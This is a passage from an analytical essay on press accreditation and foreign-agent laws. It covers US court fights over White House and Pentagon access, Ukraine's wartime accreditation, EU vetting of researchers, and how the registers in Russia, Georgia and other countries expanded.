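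Where somebody must choose which reporters to accredit, opponents of government control often propose that the journalism profession do it. The Gambia Press Union wants an independent media body to handle accreditation and the Media Council to deal with ethics and complaints. Experienced reporters are probably better than civil servants at recognising real reporting, and they have less reason to protect a minister.

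They may also be protecting their own interests, though. Established journalists gain when fewer people can compete with them, and a degree requirement does not exclude those who already have the degree. The association that Schmidt had to join in Costa Rica was a professional body. In The Gambia, the union is defending its position as the main accreditor as well as a principle. That does not make its objections wrong, but a new online outlet might reasonably want to be able to appeal to someone outside the union.

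Governments can also take over professional bodies or win their loyalty. In 2015 the Centre for Law and Democracy reported that Jordan allowed only members of the Jordanian Press Association to practise journalism. Expulsion effectively barred a journalist from working in the country. In September 2000 the association expelled its own secretary general, Nidal Mansour, for helping to found a group that promotes press freedom. In Syria a journalists' syndicate drew up the list of people who could work as journalists, and the information minister had to ratify it. Some Arab governments also gave journalists special benefits, which made their associations less willing to criticise officials.

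The Gambian union's proposal carries some of the same risk. The union wants a statute to recognise the Media Council, which would give the council more authority over outlets that ignore it. But a later parliament could amend the statute to let a minister appoint the council's members or to make its approval compulsory.

Voluntary membership removes most of the danger, because a reporter who falls out with one association can join another, or none, and continue to work. It does not help where a single card is the only way to get in, as it may be at a parliament or a courthouse. A committee of journalists that controls such a card can exclude a rival just as a ministry could exclude a critic, so applicants need published criteria and an independent appeal in either case.

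## The case for narrow accreditation that courts can review

Those who would limit accreditation but not forbid it care less about who approves applicants than about how they are approved. They want narrow, public criteria that have nothing to do with an applicant's opinions, written reasons for every refusal, and review by a court.

These conditions depend on one another. Published criteria give a judge something to compare a refusal with, as Justice Brennan argued in the Lakewood case. But a rejected reporter can't tell which criterion she failed to meet unless the ministry gives reasons, and those reasons are little use to her if nobody outside the ministry will hear an appeal.

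If this view is right, officials who punish a critic where these conditions apply should lose in court, and soon enough for the critic to get back to work. The United States is a good place to check this prediction, because a court imposed most of the conditions on the White House in 1977 and officials have tested them repeatedly since 2018.

### Sherrill v. Knight

Robert Sherrill, Washington correspondent for The Nation, applied for a White House press pass in 1966. He already had passes for the House and Senate press galleries. The Secret Service, which guards the president, investigated him, turned him down and asked the White House press secretary not to tell Sherrill or his employer what it had found. When Sherrill asked why he had been rejected, Secret Service staff said they couldn't tell him.

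Six years later, an official who was rejecting a freedom-of-information request mentioned that Sherrill had been arrested and fined for assault in Florida. It came out only after he sued that the Secret Service had also relied on an older assault charge in Texas and on an allegation that he was "mentally unbalanced". Both the Florida assault and the allegation involved a press secretary to Florida's governor. Sherrill might have wanted to point this out, but no one had asked him.

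In *Robert Sherrill v. H. Stuart Knight* (McGowan 1977), the federal appeals court in Washington said that the Constitution does not oblige the White House to have a press room, and that a president may give interviews to whichever journalists he likes. But because the White House had opened its press facilities to Washington journalists in general, it could not exclude one arbitrarily or for less than compelling reasons. About 1,600 people held passes in 1975. The president's safety was clearly a compelling reason, but the court found the phrase "reasons of security" too vague.

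The court therefore required the Secret Service to publish the standard it actually used, tell a rejected applicant the facts behind the refusal, let the applicant reply, and then issue a final decision with written reasons. The reply would help expose arbitrary refusals, and the written reasons would show whether officials had relied on facts they had not disclosed to the applicant.

The ruling left officials a lot of discretion. A lower court had ordered "narrow and specific" standards, but the appeals judges thought presidential security was too unpredictable for that. They asked only whether an applicant was a potential source of physical danger serious enough to justify exclusion, and they expected later courts to defer to the Secret Service's answer. Sherrill had by then waited eleven years for a pass, and the judges did not order anyone to give him one.

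The Knight Institute's *Revocation of White House Press Passes* describes a Justice Department memo that applied the ruling to reporters for Soviet news organizations. In November 2018 a judge restored the pass of CNN's Jim Acosta three days after the network sued. The following year another judge did the same for Brian Karem of Playboy, whose pass the White House had suspended after an altercation with a former Trump aide. The judge agreed with the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal-aid group for journalists, that the White House needed an "explicit and meaningful" standard before it could suspend a pass.

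### The Associated Press and the Oval Office

The press pool is a small, rotating group of reporters and photographers who follow the president into places that can't hold the whole press corps, such as the Oval Office and Air Force One. On 11 February 2025 the White House barred Associated Press (AP) reporters from pool events because the news agency kept calling the Gulf of Mexico by that name after President Trump renamed it the "Gulf of America". The reporters kept their press passes, so the facts of their dispute differed from those of Sherrill's case.

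AP sued ten days later. At the first hearing, Judge Trevor McFadden said the ban "seems pretty clearly viewpoint discrimination", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025). But he refused to lift it on an emergency basis. On 8 April he ordered the White House to restore AP's access while the case continued. He wrote that if the government opens its doors to some journalists, it cannot shut out others because of their viewpoints. The order took effect on 14 April, as Bloomberg Law's *Court Rules Trump Can Exclude Journalists From Oval Office* reports, 62 days after the exclusion began.

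The next day the White House abolished the pool place normally reserved for news agencies, so Reuters and Bloomberg lost their guaranteed turn as well. It said that outlets would be eligible for the pool "irrespective of the substantive viewpoint" they expressed, according to Erie News Now's *White House ban on Associated Press can continue, appeals court rules*. This met the demand for neutrality on paper, but the president's staff, who had taken over the selection from the correspondents' association in February, could still choose the pool without having to explain their choices.

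In June an appeals panel suspended most of McFadden's order by two votes to one. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that the government has not opened the Oval Office and similar spaces for private speech, so the president may consider a journalist's viewpoint when deciding whom to admit. The panel left the order in force for the much larger East Room. The full appeals court declined to intervene in July 2025, which seems to be the latest ruling in the case.

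A panel heard the main appeal that November. Courthouse News reported that the judges worried about letting a president exclude anyone for their speech, but also about having to issue an injunction against the president. According to News From The States, Judge Gregory Katsas also said that if AP won, the White House could stop designating events as pool events the next day.

A year after that hearing, the appeal was apparently still undecided. Since February 2025, AP has had an enforceable right to its old access for less than two months. The exclusion was never total, since AP's journalists kept their passes and still got some chances to question the president. But AP is one of the world's largest news agencies, with good lawyers and a judge who thought its case was strong, and it has still spent most of two years without the access it sued for.

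### Three outlets and a six-day ban

On 18 September 2026 President Trump announced on social media that he was banning CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House because he considered their reporting false. This time the White House took away the passes themselves. The outlets sued on 21 September. Just after midnight on 24 September, Judge Timothy Kelly, who had also restored Acosta's pass, ordered the White House to readmit them. Their reporters were back around noon that day, six days after the announcement.

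Kelly based his first order on the lack of a fair procedure (Law360, *White House Must Restore Press Passes To CNN, Others*). In October he extended the protection until trial and found that the ban had probably also violated the outlets' freedom of speech (CBS News, *Judge blocks Trump's White House ban targeting CNN, MS NOW and Politico*, 2026). The administration appealed the next day (Katz, *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling Blocking CNN, MS NOW and Politico White House Ban*, 2026).

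This is the best recent evidence for the middle view. A 1977 precedent established the procedure the judge should look for, the White House had not followed it, and the outlets were back within a week. *Trump's press ban stumbles day before hearing* (Klasfeld, 2026) describes another ruling that helped the outlets the day before the hearing, in a case about a clergyman who wanted to demonstrate on the steps of the US Capitol. In an opinion also written by Judge Rao, the appeals court held that restrictions must be reasonable and viewpoint-neutral even in a place that is not a general forum for speech.

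The outlets were also lucky that the president had said publicly that the ban was about bias and inaccuracy. Because of this, Kelly did not accept the government lawyers' claim that it concerned national security. A more discreet official would have cited security from the start and not mentioned the coverage. Kelly would then have had much less reason to doubt the security claim, and under the Sherrill ruling judges are supposed to defer to the Secret Service about danger.

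The order also did not restore all of CNN's access. While the order was in force, the White House excluded the network from a state dinner and a presidential flight, and took Real America's Voice, a pro-Trump outlet, on the flight instead.

### The Pentagon's rules

In autumn 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required reporters who wanted a Pentagon pass to accept new written rules. Most news organizations objected chiefly to a rule against soliciting information from defence staff without official authorization, even if the information was unclassified. A reporter who asked a colonel why a weapons programme was late could have broken it. The department said it was trying to prevent leaks that endanger operations.

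At least 30 outlets gave up their passes in mid-October, including Fox News and Newsmax, which are not hostile to the administration. About 15 reporters signed. The Pentagon then invited mostly conservative outlets to fill the empty places. One of them, The American Conservative, declined because it would not accept advance restrictions on what it could publish.

Every reporter could read these rules before deciding whether to sign, but publishing them did little for press freedom because they gave officials power over ordinary reporting. Those who favour narrow accreditation therefore have to insist that the criteria be narrow as well as public.

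The New York Times sued on 4 December 2025. On 20 March 2026, 156 days after the walkout, Judge Paul Friedman held the policy unconstitutional and ordered the Pentagon to restore Times reporters' passes. On the next business day, the Pentagon replaced the parts he had struck down with a requirement that staff escort pass-holders at all times, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

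In April Friedman ruled that the escort rule violated his order. A divided appeals panel suspended that decision later that month, citing precedent on how far an agency may revise a policy after a court has blocked it. In July a district judge blocked the escorts again, on First Amendment grounds. On 16 July the appeals court let them continue (Singh 2026, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists*), which seems to be the latest ruling. The court agreed to hear the full appeal quickly.

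An escort rule is easier to defend than a rule against asking questions, because it applies to every outlet and many secure buildings have one. But much of the value of a Pentagon pass comes from unplanned conversations with officers, and few officers will tell a reporter about a failing programme while a press official listens. The Times won its case against the first policy but did not recover the access it had before October 2025.

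| Dispute | Exclusion began | Court-ordered access began | Days | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, pool events | 11 February 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 62 | Order mostly suspended since June 2025, appeal apparently undecided |
| New York Times, Pentagon | 15 October 2025 | 20 March 2026 | 156 | Pass-holders need an escort, appeal under way |
| CNN, MS NOW and Politico, White House | 18 September 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 6 | Passes protected until trial, government has appealed |

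### Ukraine's military accreditation

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, reporting from Ukraine itself posed an obvious danger, unlike in the American disputes. A photograph of a damaged building could help Russian gunners correct their aim, and a video could reveal where a unit was sleeping. On 3 March 2022 Ukraine's commander-in-chief issued Order No. 73, which required journalists to have military accreditation to work in combat areas and listed the details they could not publish, such as the location and strength of units. In 2023 the military added a system of zones. Accredited reporters could work freely in green zones, needed a press officer in yellow ones and could not enter red ones.

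Even strong critics of licensing would struggle to object to some control of this kind. The order was public, and most of its restrictions concerned facts that an enemy could use. But officials also used accreditation in ways that had less to do with enemy targeting. In November 2022 the military cancelled the accreditation of several journalists, including crews from CNN and Sky News, who had entered the newly liberated city of Kherson before it gave permission. After protests, it restored accreditation to at least some of them.

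In 2023 Anton Skyba, a Ukrainian photographer who worked for Canada's Globe and Mail, had trouble renewing his accreditation card. The security service questioned him about an alleged Russian passport, which he denied having, and wanted him to take a lie-detector test. He got the card after Ukrainian journalists campaigned for him. A security service at war may have good reason to question someone, and it can't always disclose what prompted its suspicion. But public pressure settled Skyba's case, and a less well-known freelancer might not have had any.

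Accreditation also doesn't cover everyone who can publish dangerous information. In March 2022 a Russian missile destroyed a shopping centre in Kyiv, and the security service blamed a video of military vehicles that a local resident had posted online. He was not a journalist and would never have applied for a press card. That month Ukraine made it a crime for anyone to publish certain information about the movement of troops and weapons. Such a law can also be too broad, but it covers harmful disclosures by anyone. Accreditation is still useful for controlling who enters a combat area, and it is easiest to justify when officials use it only for that.

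### Vetted researchers in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what supporters of the middle view want. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers some of their internal data. A team might use this data to study how a video app's recommendation system treats teenagers who have watched clips about dieting, which outsiders cannot learn from public posts alone.

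The national regulator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the final decision on approving researchers. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media commission, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers elsewhere can apply through their own country's regulator, which gives a first opinion.

The act requires applicants to belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure. They must study risks that the act covers, such as harm to minors or to elections, request only the data they need, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The criteria do not include their opinions or whether their earlier work embarrassed a platform.

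Under the detailed rules, the regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or tell the applicant why it will not. The platform cannot veto the researcher, but it can ask the regulator to amend the request, only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator then decides. The regulator can end a researcher's access later, but must first let the researcher respond. Researchers whose applications fail have no special appeal under the act, so they have to use the national courts. In Ireland that usually means judicial review, which is expensive and mostly concerns whether a decision was lawful.

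The scheme opened on 29 October 2025, and the first decisions were not due until late February 2026, so the record is too short to show whether regulators treat applicants they find inconvenient fairly. The design avoids the worst conflict of interest because approved researchers mainly investigate companies rather than the regulator. However, Ireland's economy depends heavily on some of those companies, and a study of how a platform handled a government's own posts would recreate part of the conflict.

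Its criteria also shut out many oversight bodies. An NGO can qualify if it does scientific research, but a newspaper generally can't. The act has a looser rule for data that is already public, which covers non-profit groups and doesn't require a regulator's approval. Platforms can still obstruct researchers' access to this data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for doing so.

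### Courts, officials and rewritten rules

The case for narrow accreditation depends on courts acting quickly. CNN could cover the White House from outside for six days without much loss, but the Times was out of the Pentagon for five months, and stories its reporters might have picked up in the corridors are probably gone. The outlets in these disputes could also all pay for a long lawsuit. A freelancer or small NGO usually can't, and an official who knows this can refuse them at little risk. Courts or legislators could let existing pass-holders keep their access until a court rules, unless officials can show an immediate danger. First-time applicants would still need a short deadline for decisions and a cheap appeal.

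Court review also works only if officials obey the rulings. In the American cases they mostly did what the orders literally required, and the reporters got back into the building. Russia ignores the European Court of Human Rights, so better criteria would not have helped the NGOs that won their case before it. A court also cannot check criteria it never sees, which is already a concern with the unpublished criteria for AI "trusted partners".

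The hardest problem may be officials who comply with a court order and then write a new rule. The White House abolished the news agencies' place in the pool a day after the order in AP's favor took effect, and the Pentagon wrote its escort rule over a weekend. Hungary's parliament repealed its law on foreign-funded NGOs after losing in the EU's highest court, then passed another law against foreign influence in 2023. Each new rule has to be challenged separately, and officials can usually write rules faster than judges can review them. Without some limit on this, a newspaper can win every final judgment and still be excluded most of the time. A legislature could require officials who have lost such a case to get the court's approval before they replace the rule, though judges might be reluctant to supervise a ministry so closely, and the delay could be dangerous in a real emergency.

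## Do narrow rules stay narrow? Russia, Georgia and similar laws

Russia has amended its foreign-agent law many times since 2012, and almost every change has extended it to more people or made the consequences of being listed more severe. The first version covered NGOs that took foreign money and engaged in politics, but the current one can apply to almost anyone who publishes an opinion. If most such laws develop this way, careful drafting protects people only temporarily, and the case for narrow accreditation is weaker than it looks.

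### How Russia widened its law

Parliament passed the original law in July 2012, two months after Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency and faced mass protests. An NGO that met both conditions had to apply for registration or risk a fine of up to 500,000 roubles. Almost no group applied, and in 2014 parliament let the justice ministry list NGOs without their consent. By 2016 at least 30 groups had closed rather than carry the label, according to Pousadela.

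In November 2017 the American arm of RT, a Russian state television network, registered as a foreign agent in the United States under pressure from the US government. Within weeks Russia extended its own foreign agent law to foreign media organizations that received foreign money, as nearly all of them did. The ministry first designated Voice of America, the television channel Current Time and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), all funded by the US government.

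The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024) describes how Russia then extended the law to individuals. From December 2019 the ministry could list a person who received foreign money and helped to create or spread the work of a listed outlet. A year later parliament dropped the requirement of a link to the media. The ministry could now list anyone who received foreign money and either engaged in political activity or deliberately gathered information about Russia's military capabilities. Over the next two years the ministry added more than 100 people, among them election monitors, lawyers and a satirist.

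None of these versions set a minimum sum, so officials could find a payment for almost anyone they wanted to list. The ministry listed Artem Vazhenkov, an election monitor, because he had cashed in his airline miles with someone who was not Russian. The League of Voters Foundation, which also monitored elections, was fined, listed and then dissolved over a donation of less than €3 that it had no way to trace to a foreigner.

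In July 2022 a new act replaced all the earlier rules and dropped the requirement of foreign funding. The ministry may now list any person or organization that has received foreign support or is "under foreign influence in other forms" and that does one of several things, such as publishing information for the general public. Influence includes persuasion, and a Russian who receives money from abroad counts as a foreign source. On a literal reading, a blogger in Kazan could qualify because a friend employed by a German company persuaded her to write about prisons.

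| Year | Whom the change brought in | What could trigger a listing |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | NGOs | Any foreign money plus "political activity" |
| 2017 | Foreign media organizations | Any foreign money |
| 2019 | Individuals and Russian companies working with listed media | Foreign money plus creating or sharing a listed outlet's material |
| 2020 | Any individual, and informal groups | Foreign money plus "political activity" or, for individuals, gathering military information |
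| 2022 | Any person or organization | Foreign support or "influence", plus political activity, publishing or similar conduct |

Russian officials produced no evidence of foreign direction or control in any of the 107 applications before the European Court. A recent British law and the American act both require such direction or control.

### What follows a listing

People and groups on the register must put a notice on everything they publish, including each social media post. Rules made in 2020 required media outlets to display the notice in type twice the size of the main text. Officials fined the coordinator of an environmental group 100,000 roubles (about €1,500 at the time) for publishing an obituary without the notice.

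Every unlabelled item can be a separate offence, so the fines add up quickly. RFE/RL and its director were fined a total of 948.8 million roubles, about €16 million, in 1,044 cases. International Memorial, one of Russia's best-known NGOs, documented Soviet political repression and was fined nine times for unlabelled posts. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court dissolved it for "gross and repetitive" violations of the labelling rules, which the government had defended as a way to inform readers.

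A group that receives the label probably also loses part of its audience. In a 2023 survey by the All-Russian Centre for the Study of Public Opinion, 61 percent of respondents defined foreign agents as traitors who spread lies for money from unfriendly states. If an outlet that interested them were labelled, 24 percent of respondents would stop using it and 14 percent would use it less, by their own account, though 46 percent said it would make no difference. Wartime polls in Russia call for some caution, because respondents may hesitate to tell a stranger that they trust a labelled newspaper.

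The 2022 act also shut listed people out of much of public life. In addition to the bans on teaching and civil-service work, it bars them from holding elected office or supporting election campaigns. Shops must sell their books in opaque wrapping with an adults-only mark. By 2024 the act also banned Russian companies from advertising in listed people's media, which deprived popular YouTube interviewers of their main domestic income. In spring 2025 Putin signed a law that barred listed people from any educational or awareness-raising activity, as The Moscow Times' *Putin signs law expanding criteria for foreign agent designations* (2025) reports.

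Parliament then restricted listed people's access to their income. Since March 2025, Russian payers have had to put these people's royalties, rent and some other income into special accounts. The owners can't withdraw the money until the ministry removes them from the register. For example, a listed journalist living in Berlin can't spend the rent from her Moscow flat.

Prosecution has become easier too. Since October 2025, a person on the register can face a criminal case after one administrative violation, where it previously took two within a year, according to *Foreign agents*, a country guide by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house, has called Russia's law one of the most liberal of its kind, with penalties among the lowest, according to OVD-Info (2025), a Russian human rights project. He is partly right. The usual maximum sentence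 under Russia's criminal code, as it stood in 2024, was two years, against five under the American act. But the American penalty is for people who wilfully hide work they do for a foreign principal, whereas a Russian on the register can face trial for forgetting to label a post, even one about a personal subject.

Russia's parliament passed further amendments in June 2026. According to *Amendments to Russia’s Foreign Agents Legislation*, by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), banks must answer official requests about listed people's accounts within three working days. Listed groups may no longer carry public-interest advertising, such as a health campaign, and a group whose request to be removed from the list fails must usually wait a year to try again. The amendments also removed some of the ordinary legal safeguards against sudden or excessive official demands.

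In the same month, Putin signed a law allowing the state to seize the assets of Russians abroad once prosecutors had charged them, without waiting for a verdict. It applies from September 2026 and covers offences including breaches of the foreign-agent law, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law to Seize Property of Exiled Dissidents Before Trial* (2026). Under these two changes, an exile fined once for a missing label could face a criminal charge for the next one and lose her flat before a verdict.

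### "Undesirable" organizations

Russia keeps a separate list of "undesirable" organizations under a 2015 law. The prosecutor general's office can add any foreign or international organization that it considers a threat to the constitutional order, defence or security, and the justice ministry publishes the list. A foreign agent may, at least in theory, keep working if it accepts the label and the paperwork, but an undesirable organization must stop all activity in Russia, and Russians who take part in its work break the law.

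A law of June 2021 extended the ban to Russian citizens and organizations anywhere in the world. Organizing an "undesirable" organization's operations on Russian territory carries a maximum sentence of six years, according to *Putin Signs Law Criminalizing Links To 'Undesirable' Organizations*. In August 2026 the Justice Ministry added six more organizations, from Georgia, the United States, Germany and Italy, to its list of undesirable organizations, Филинова (2026) reported in the newspaper Izvestia (*Минюст РФ внес шесть организаций в список нежелательных*).

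The two lists reinforce each other. A Russian reporter who writes for a news site in Riga that has been designated "undesirable" risks prosecution for taking part in its work, and the ministry can cite his articles for the site as a reason to add him to the foreign-agent register.

### The register and the draft order on bank records

According to *Штрафы иноагентов выросли* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency АПН, the register had 1,304 entries by 20 November 2026, 179 of them new that year, and there had been 263 removals since it began. The 1,304 entries seem to include those removed, so about 1,040 people and organizations were probably still subject to the rules. The ministry often removes organizations after they have closed, so many removals are not a sign of leniency. From January to September 2026, the media regulator opened 189 cases against listed people and groups, and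 courts fined them 14.8 million roubles, 72 percent more than a year earlier.

In 2023 a parliamentary committee disclosed that, besides the public register, the ministry kept a closed list of people "affiliated" with foreign agents. The list had 861 names by December 2022. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that officials had identified most of the people on it during election campaigns.

In November 2026 the ministry published a draft order that would give it much more information about such connections. Meduza, an exiled news site that Russia has placed on both lists, describes the order in *Russia’s Justice Ministry seeks bank records on ‘foreign agents’* (2026). Banks would have to hand over information about listed people, including their cash withdrawals, their online payments and the mobile numbers whose bills they pay. The order would also cover anyone who sends money to a listed person.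 For an individual sender, the bank would give the ministry a full name, registered address, current location, account number and linked phone numbers. The ministry expects the order to take effect on 24 December 2026.

The order is much better suited to identifying small donors in Russia than to tracing foreign money, though supporters of disclosure could defend it on the second ground. A foreign government that wanted to pay a Russian journalist secretly would be unlikely to use a Russian retail bank. The order could more easily identify a retired teacher in Omsk who sends 500 roubles a month to a reporter she admires, and she may well stop once she hears about it.

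### What the ministry gives as its reasons

The justice ministry announces new entries in short notices that explain in a few sentences why it has listed someone, so readers can check what the law is now used for. The notice of 21 August 2026, Минюст России's *О реестре иностранных агентов* (2026) ("On the register of foreign agents"), added seven names. The ministry added six more on 23 October, eight on 20 November and four on 4 December, for a total of 25.

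The count below covers four reasons. "Foreign money" includes any mention of foreign funding or support. "The war" means the ministry said the person or group had opposed the invasion of Ukraine. "False information" means the ministry's standard phrase about spreading unreliable information, usually on official decisions and policy. "Contact" means creating or sharing material from people or groups already on either list, or otherwise dealing with them. Most entries have several reasons, so the rows add up to more than the number of entries.

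| Notice | Entries | Foreign money | The war | False information | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 23 October | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 November | 8 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 December | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 2 | 18 | 24 | 23 |

Two of the 25 entries mention foreign money, the original reason for the law. One is for Mavi Group, a company that the ministry said had foreign financing. The other is for the International Union of German Culture, an association of nonprofits, which had received "support" from foreign sources that the ministry did not describe further. These are also the only two entries that do not mention contact with listed parties.

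The four notices cover only 25 of the more than 180 names that the ministry added in 2026, and they are not a random sample. The ministry published other notices in between, including one on 18 September that listed a man partly for receiving foreign financial support. The October notice is quite different from the other three, which shows how much a few entries can shift the totals. Officials may also have had reasons that they did not publish.

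Still, the ministry's own figures support the same reading. Deputy justice minister Oleg Sviridenko said that only 4 percent of those listed in 2025 received foreign funding, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Justice Ministry says 96% of new ‘foreign agents’ receive no foreign* (2026). He used this to argue for the wider definition. If money were still the only criterion, he asked, "Where would all the rest be?" Meduza also cites a study by OVD-Info, which found that 80 percent of new entries concerned opposition to the war or support for Ukraine, close to the 18 in 25 here.

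The ministry did not identify a false statement in any of the 25 entries. A listed journalist who wanted to challenge the accusation would have to guess which article it concerned. Anyone who writes about government policy and disagrees with the official account could face the same accusation.

Contact has a different effect, because each new entry on the register can lead to others by creating more material that is risky to share and more people who are risky to interview. On 4 September the ministry listed the newspaper Novaya Gazeta and named more than 100 people as "participants" in its work, including the chairman of the liberal party Yabloko, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian authorities add Novaya Gazeta to ‘foreign agents’ registry* (2026) reports. The 2022 act extends the labelling duty to a listed body's participants as well as its founders and members, so this entry may impose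 that duty on everyone it names.

The ministry says 14 of the 15 individuals in the four notices live outside Russia. A ban on teaching in Russian schools hardly matters to someone in Vilnius, but the state can still hurt her by seizing her flat or identifying her donors. This may be why the newest rules concentrate on property and bank accounts.

### Georgia from 2023 to 2026

Georgia is a useful comparison because it began with a much more competitive political system than Russia's, a lively press and a realistic hope of joining the European Union. Its first law also set a numerical threshold, which left officials less room for interpretation than Russian officials had.

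Georgia's ruling party introduced the bill in March 2023 and withdrew it after large protests. It brought the bill back a year later and passed it, despite more protests. NGOs and media outlets that received over 20 percent of their income from abroad had to register as "serving the interests of a foreign power" and file detailed annual accounts. A group that refused could be fined 25,000 lari, about $9,300, and the justice ministry could register it against its will.

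Most of the groups the law targeted refused to register. At the start of 2026, 385 of 3,987 active noncommercial organizations had registered, according to official figures cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). Many of the rest presumably had too little foreign income for the law to apply, so the proportion does not measure defiance. However, only three of the 136 organizations that had jointly challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights registered. By late February 2026, the authorities had not fined anyone for refusing.

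After a similar boycott in Russia, parliament let officials list groups themselves. Georgia's parliament responded to its boycott with a second law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of April 2025. According to its explanatory note, the first law had failed because most foreign-funded groups would not register. The new act applies to anyone who pursues a foreign principal's interests in Georgia under its direction or control, at its request or with its financing. This can include telling international partners about human rights in the country. Violations can bring up to five years in prison, and officials can again list people themselves. Yet by December 2025 the new register contained only 12 agents. At least seven organizations had received letters demanding to know why they had not registered. Five replied that the act did not apply to their work, and heard nothing more.

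Control over grants has done more damage than either register. In April 2025 parliament required foreign donors to get the government's approval before giving money to Georgian groups, and set the fine for accepting an unapproved grant at twice its value. In June it extended the definition of a grant to include technical and expert help. Amendments in March 2026 made unauthorized foreign funding a crime punishable by up to six years in prison, and they apply retroactively. A decree requires grants to fit the government's programme and "the state's interests".

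The government told Human Rights Watch that it had received 222 applications worth about 109 million lari between April 2025 and June 2026. It had approved 177 and rejected only ten, but the 35 still under review were worth more than 44 million lari, around two-fifths of all the money requested. The average pending grant was nearly four times as large as the average approved one. Large grants may simply take longer to examine, but a delay can also have the same effect as a refusal without being counted as one.

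The count also omits grants for which nobody applied. Georgia's prime minister told an expert appointed by the OSCE that the government approves grants without "political content", so donors can work out which proposals not to submit. The known refusals are consistent with that statement. One refused grant was for a British embassy project in which four groups would have monitored the 2025 local elections. Another was for healthcare run by an LGBT organization, whose director said the authorities gave no explanation.

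Some of the worst harm came from measures outside the NGO laws. In 2025 the authorities froze the bank accounts of 12 organizations in an investigation into alleged sabotage by protesters. They had not charged any of the groups by July 2026. One group had enough money to operate until the end of that year but could not use it, and told Human Rights Watch that the freeze had hurt it more than any of the new laws. Another group said that the judge, in giving reasons for the freeze, mentioned 30 gas masks and protective goggles, which the group said it had bought for staff at the protests.

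A Georgian research centre found that only 37 of 114 community organizations active in 2024 were still operating in 2025. In a separate survey of 100 people from civic groups, 94 percent said their organizations had cut back their activities. The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association suspended free legal aid. Knowledge Café, which runs a community space, turned down a foreign donor's equipment for robotics workshops because it did not want to attract attention. A disability group considered registering under the 2024 law, then found that the ministry wanted medical data about the people the group served.

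These figures need some care because they come largely from organizations that oppose the laws, and groups in distress may be readier to answer such a survey. International aid also fell sharply around this time, as Just Security's *Distorted Laws on “Foreign Agents” Threaten Democracy* notes, so some groups would have closed anyway. But aid cuts don't explain why a solvent organization would refuse robotics kits, or why security officers questioned a former public defender about what he had told the OSCE's expert.

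Russia took ten years to go from its first register to a law that applied even to those without foreign money. Georgia took about two years to go from a reporting duty with modest fines to prison terms for unapproved grants. Georgia's government could study Russia's experience, and it faced an NGO sector that had openly refused to comply.

### Kyrgyzstan, Nicaragua and El Salvador

Kyrgyzstan, Nicaragua and El Salvador have gone in the same direction at different speeds. Kyrgyzstan's law of April 2024 is the closest to Russia's original. According to an earlier essay by Human Rights Watch, many groups dissolved themselves or stopped work before the registration deadline. Nicaragua's law of October 2020 covered private citizens as well as NGOs and media outlets, required monthly reports and barred those on the register from politics. The government has since closed more than 5,600 organizations,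 about 80 percent of those that had existed, including 1,500 on a single day in August 2024. A separate 2022 law on nonprofits made much of this possible, so the foreign-agent law doesn't account for all the closures. In El Salvador, foreign pressure helped to stop a bill in 2021, but the government revived it in May 2025 and passed it within days. Many of the human rights defenders and journalists who had stayed through earlier threats then left the country.

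### Whether the law is a cause or a symptom

These histories suggest that foreign-agent laws lead to repression, but a ruler may also decide to suppress critics first and then pass such a law as one of several means. Just Security's article treats the laws as an indicator that autocratic conditions are taking hold. Human Rights Watch points out in its essay that Turkmenistan hardly needs one because it never allowed independent groups to develop. On this second view, a foreign-agent law is a warning sign, and repealing it would achieve little if the same rulers stayed in power.

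A lot of evidence fits this view. Russia passed its foreign agent law after the protests of 2012, and Nicaragua's law followed a crackdown that had begun with protests in 2018. Governments can also close a group without such a law. The Moscow Helsinki Group, Russia's oldest human rights organization, gave up foreign funding in 2012 to avoid the foreign agent label. A Moscow court dissolved it anyway in January 2023, because it had worked outside the region where it was registered. Georgia's account freezes are a similar case.

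The American act of 1938 is the clearest example of a law that did not follow Russia's path. Its original terms were broad, and prosecutors misused them. In 1951 they tried the Black scholar and peace campaigner W. E. B. Du Bois, then 83, for failing to register as a foreign agent. An independent judge acquitted him because prosecutors had not shown any foreign connection, and in 1966 legislators who could lose their seats narrowed the law's wording.

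In other countries, politics seems to have mattered more than the text of the law. Ukraine's parliament passed restrictions on foreign-funded groups in January 2014 and repealed them within two weeks, under pressure from mass protests. Ethiopia's 2009 law banned organizations with more than 10 percent foreign funding from human rights work. It lasted ten years, until a new government replaced it. Australia's parliament heavily amended its 2018 bill after academics, charities and journalists objected. The final version covers work for foreign governments and political organizations, but not for every foreign person.

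Israel is harder to classify. Its 2016 law required groups that got more than half their money from foreign governments to disclose this in their publications. Of the 27 organizations immediately affected, 25 were human rights groups critical of Israeli policy towards Palestinians. By 2019 the registrar had done almost nothing to enforce the law. But in 2025 a bill to tax foreign donations at 80 percent advanced in parliament, so the 2016 law may have been a first step rather than evidence that a badly aimed law can be harmless in a country with strong courts and an open press.

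The symptom explanation accounts for why such laws appear, but the laws also make further restrictions easier. When Russia's parliament wanted to stop critics from teaching, and later to restrict their access to their bank accounts, it already had a list of names, a ministry department to maintain it and a label that most people associated with treason. Each new restriction needed only another clause about what foreign agents may not do. Without the register, officials would have had to build a separate case against each teacher or journalist, which would have taken more time and attracted more attention, though it would not have stopped a determined government.

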